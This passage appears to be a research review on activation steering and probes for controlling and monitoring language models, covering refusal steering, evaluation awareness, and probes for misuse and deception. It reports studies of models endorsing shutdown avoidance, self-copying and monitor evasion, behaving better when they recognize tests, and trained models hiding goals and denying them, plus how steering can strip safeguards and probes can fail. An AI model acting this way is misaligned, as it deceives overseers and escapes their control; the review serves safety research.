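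- **Intervention:** Changing an activation changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the change has an effect under the tested conditions.
- **Counterfactual:** A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. This is a claim about one case, and it doesn't automatically apply to other requests.

A successful steering test belongs to the second level. If the vector beats its controls on new inputs, researchers can say that adding it increases the behavior on similar inputs. They can't conclude that the model normally uses this direction for the behavior, that no other direction would work, or that the vector will still work against a new kind of attack. To test whether the model relies on the direction, they would need to erase it during ordinary prompted runs.

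A failed steering test shows only that the tested vectors didn't work at the tested layers and strengths. To support a claimed lag, the same thorough search for a steering vector should fail at an early checkpoint where prompting works reliably, then succeed at a later one. The vector that works at the later checkpoint should also fail when applied to the early one.

Even then, the lag would apply only to the kinds of vector the researchers tried. Copying all the activations from a prompted run would still produce the behavior at the early checkpoint.

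## What does the gap mean for controlling and monitoring safety-relevant behavior?

Developers can use a model's activations to control its behavior or to monitor it. To control a behavior, they must be able to steer it, but to monitor it they only need to decode it from the activations, because the monitor's alarm can trigger a refusal or a human review. A behavior that is hard to steer may therefore still be easy to monitor.

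### Steering refusal, sycophancy and harmful traits

Steering can change safety-relevant behaviors. Steering along a single direction turned safety refusals on or off in two models, Raj's vectors raised and lowered sycophancy, and Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors matched prompting on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. These interventions also had side effects, such as the 10-point average drop on math problems in Raj's tests.

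Prompting may be a simpler control than internal intervention. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios designed to get a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. The 30-billion-parameter chat model proposed or endorsed such behavior in 81.69% of responses when a short instruction favored finishing the task without interruption, and in 2.82% when the instruction forbade such behavior. The study had no neutral condition, so the results don't show how much the second instruction improved on the model's ordinary behavior.

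The paper also points out a dilemma for models with public weights. Whatever makes a model easier for developers to control, such as a direction that reliably controls refusal, can also help someone remove its safeguards.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five steering methods to reduce this over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the steered models' general ability and their refusal of harmful requests, both with and without an added jailbreak (text designed to get around safety training).

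One method tried to protect proper refusals. It found a direction for mistaken refusals, removed the part that overlapped with the direction for proper ones, and erased what was left from the model's activations. The table shows its results before and after steering, out of 100:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
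| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

This intervention made every model less safe under jailbreaks, and across all five methods the drop ranged from 5 to 30 points. A developer who ran only the ordinary checks would have approved it, because fluency and accuracy barely changed and the models still refused plain harmful requests.

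One possible reason is that, in a two-dimensional projection of the activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A change that makes a model more willing to answer requests in that region will affect both harmless requests and jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength using plain harmful requests, so the selection process didn't penalize this weakness. Including jailbreaks in that selection might help, but possibly only against the kinds included.

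Vectors with no connection to refusal can weaken it too. In open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding a random vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Vectors for harmless concepts raised it slightly more. A vector that made a model comply with one harmful request usually didn't make it comply with another, so passing a few refusal tests is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

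Side effects can also be counterintuitive. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Developers also steer models during safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so developers try to suppress that recognition and check whether its behavior gets worse.

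Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Developers sometimes set aside tests that a model recognizes. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios such as blackmail because the model often said it recognized the test.

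Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation and with vectors built from contrasts such as "fiction" and "real scenario". *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this made the model mention tests less and sometimes misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a secondhand account, puts the rise in misaligned behavior at 0% to 8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, another outside summary, reports that similar steering made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview showed misaligned behavior less often than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

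These changes may not come from reduced evaluation awareness. According to gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on a blackmail scenario and found that control vectors could change behavior as much as vectors designed to affect that awareness.

Donnelly and colleagues measured the gap between prompting and steering on this problem directly. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention the test in words. They then tried to remove the sign with either a system prompt saying that the conversation was not an evaluation or a steering vector for deployment. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign:

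| Questions | No intervention | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Steering worked about as well as the prompt where the sign was already uncommon, but it left most of it in place where the model almost always recognized a test. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Telling the model it was deployed lowered the MMLU figure only to 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

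This doesn't mean developers should simply tell models they aren't being tested. The team had trained this model on documents that described the sign in terms of evaluation, so the prompt may have directly affected the rule the model learned from them. Another model might disregard the prompt or treat it as evidence of a test.

Steering could also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. The models needed special training to do this, and the training made them easier to steer, but the result undermines the assumption that a model can't detect steering.

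### What a null result means

If developers steer a model against evaluation awareness and its behavior doesn't get worse, its good behavior may still depend on recognizing the test. The steering vector may have failed to reduce recognition, or a side effect may have hidden the change in behavior.

The MMLU results illustrate how serious the first problem can be. If a model misbehaved in 20% of runs when it didn't recognize a test and never when it did, steering that lowered recognition from 99.7% to 90.6% would raise misbehavior only to about 1.9%. There would then be a 15% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 test runs. An intervention that lowered recognition to 0.1% would raise misbehavior to about 20%, which 100 runs would almost certainly reveal.

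*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of two models. It is hard to tell whether this counts against the idea that the models were hiding self-preservation, because steering in either direction lowered the self-preservation score in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The score fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering toward awareness and to 27.0% with steering away from it. If steering disrupted the model generally, that could explain both drops and could also hide an increase caused by lower awareness.

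Before relying on a null result, developers should test the vector on a model like the one with the section sign, where they can see how much recognition remains. They should also compare the vector with an opposite vector and control vectors.

### Probes that detect misuse

Misuse is the easier case for probes because researchers can usually label a request as harmful by reading it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts and some multi-turn conversations for training, then tested the probes on prompts that could exceed 900,000 tokens, among other new data. The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of attacks missed:

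| Monitor | Short prompts | Long prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Automated red-teaming | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Probe selected by the team | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

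The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores. A harmful request of 90 tokens makes up 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. Using the highest score instead catches the request but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest, which avoids both problems.

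The team got its best results by using the probe to classify clear cases and sending the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, the combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. It cost about one fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic also uses probes as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

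*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that outperformed text monitors on long conversations with agents. The team trained it on about a million labeled passages. Some came from conversations with Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, and the rest came from other models' conversations, which the team ran through Beam. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using the model Kimi K3. Both were set to flag no more than 5% of harmless conversations in validation data, and the probe flagged 5.4% in the final test.

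Results on outside data were mixed. The probe flagged only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. On isolated cybersecurity requests, it flagged 78.7% of the harmful ones and 5.7% of the harmless ones. Three text monitors caught slightly fewer harmful requests (75% to 77%) but had about half as many false alarms.

The team also replayed an automated attacker's attempts against Beam. The share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though 16 of the 88 harmful goals still had at least one undetected success. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could see the probe's alarms might do better.

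Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a probe catches 93% of them but flags 0.56% of harmless sessions. It would raise 93 correct alarms and about 5,600 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms would be correct. This is one reason to use a probe as a first filter rather than let it block users by itself.

### Probes that detect deception

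Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest results so far. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They then tested whether the probes could catch agents secretly working on a task the user hadn't requested. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything unrequested and compared the probes' scores for "Yes" and "No".

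On one set of agent tasks, the best probe's AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did. However, the text monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning. The researchers also set each threshold using the test data and told the agents to pursue the hidden tasks, so the results don't show how well a threshold set in advance would catch an agent that misbehaved without being told to.

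The probes detected some lies that researchers hadn't deliberately created. Models developed in China often give false answers about politically sensitive topics. All four kinds of probe separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in hidden ways, such as making up citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies in which the model's reasoning showed it knew the truth. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it did not flag, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

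| Detector | Lies requested by a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

Some of the drop came from the thresholds. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, meaning it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But if every score rises by the same amount in a new model, honest answers can cross the old threshold even though the ranking hasn't changed, so a probe with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

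Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same trained models, plus one of their own, using more training data and probes that read many layers and tokens. The probes' AUC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one. Better probes help, but comparing how strongly the model favored "Yes" or "No" when asked about its honesty worked about as well on average.

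In the researchers' own model, detection depended on the model's role. The model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but not to free users, and denied this to both. The probe detected 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, with a 2% false-alarm rate in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-user role. Even if so, an auditor who tested only that role would miss the goal.

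Researchers disagree about whether one probe can cover every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) raised AUC by 0.032 with a universal probe, but by 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception after seeing the results. They recommend choosing a probe for a specific threat. The larger dataset from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that a broad probe can do much better than this universal probe, but its weakest cases still support testing each threat separately.

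Further training can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning lowered the average AUC on new kinds of data to 0.376, so the probe tended to rank examples the wrong way round, even though the training never targeted it. A refitted probe can also do worse than the old one. In one of the paper's own tests, the old probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080 on the same examples, although both had been perfect on held-out data.

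### Can a behavior appear before a reliable probe for it?

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the section sign (§) from activations recorded before it appeared. They built their tools on the original model, as auditors would have to if they didn't know what a hidden behavior looked like. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. All three were close to chance on at least one dataset.

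The model therefore acted on its recognition of tests before anyone had a reliable probe for it. The information could have been in its activations, and a probe trained on examples of the sign might have found it, but the team deliberately didn't train one. Researchers may need enough labeled examples before they can monitor a new behavior, even if the model needs no more training.

Whether decodability lags behind performance during training probably depends on the behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model recalled facts long before a probe could detect truth, while Xun's probes could decode information from the Pythia models long before the models used it well in their answers. Among fully trained models, all of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to work better on more capable ones when prompts induced the lies. That is encouraging for monitoring advanced models, but it doesn't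 show whether a behavior or its decodability comes first within one training run.

Tools that don't need labels could narrow the gap. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a method for translating activations into readable descriptions revealed that the model was aware it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

### Persona vectors as training monitors

Developers can use a persona vector to monitor training without steering the model. They run each checkpoint on the same prompts, average its activations, and measure how far the average has moved along the vector for a trait such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this use along with steering, and found that personality changes after fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vectors.

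The vector may need updating over a long training run. In OLMo-3, the early and final vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so a movement of 10 units along the final direction would register as only about 3 on the early vector. Developers should rebuild the vectors regularly and check them against the model's responses. A larger reading may also reflect larger activations rather than a stronger trait.

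Anthropic also monitors internal signals during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an automated system that flags training transcripts with unusually high readings. This use tolerates mistakes fairly well because people only use the flags to choose which transcripts to read.

### One layer of defense or the basis for a safety claim?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that the detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many. The stronger hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as "there is a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal."

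The argument for using these tools now is that they add information with little extra compute. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it can check every token when a text monitor would need too much compute. It can also catch cases that a text monitor misses, as in Alfano and colleagues' tests, and it doesn't depend on the model writing honest reasoning. Its mistakes are tolerable when another monitor or a person reviews its alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that developers should use probes on any potentially risky deployment.

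The case against basing a safety claim on deception probes is that no one can measure their error rate on the behavior that matters most, which is deception that highly capable models learn on their own. Researchers have no examples of it, so they test on lies that models were prompted or deliberately trained to tell. To label those lies, they need to know what the model believes, and working that out is already a form of lie detection. Results also change with the training data, the threshold and the role the model is playing, and few tests include a model trying to evade the probe.

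Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe raises no alarm when the model denies having one. The auditor's estimate should fall to about 0.7% with the probe's error rates for business customers, but stay at 10% with those for free users. The auditor would have to know which error rates apply, and that depends on what the probe is supposed to detect.

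The evidence supports using probes to filter for misuse, where developers can measure errors on real traffic. It doesn't yet support treating a response as honest just because a deception probe didn't flag it. The case for steering deployed models is weaker than the case for probes, because a steering vector changes every response it is applied to and can weaken safeguards that nobody thought to test.

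### Checks for each use

| Use | What developers should check |
|---|---|
| Steering a deployed model | The target behavior, related safeguards and general ability, all under jailbreaks as well as ordinary requests; whether a prompt would do the job with fewer side effects |
| Steering in a safety test | That the vector reduces awareness in a model where awareness is visible; the effects of opposite and control vectors |
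| Filtering misuse with a probe | Misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold on real traffic, long conversations and attacks that adapt to the probe; whether reviewers can handle the alarms |
| Monitoring training | That movement along the vector predicts behavior at each stage; that training doesn't reward the model for lowering the reading |
| Supporting a claim about honesty | Performance on verified lies from several kinds of training, in different roles, and from models trained to evade detection, with the threshold set in advance |

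Developers should repeat these checks whenever they train the model further, since neither a vector nor a probe is certain to keep working.

The last use needs varied tests more than large ones. If a probe catches 59 out of 59 randomly chosen lies, its miss rate for that kind of lie is below 5% with 95% confidence. But this result is weak evidence about lies that a model learned in another way. Even Cooney and colleagues' 13 models cover only seven hidden behaviors, and all came from the same training recipe.
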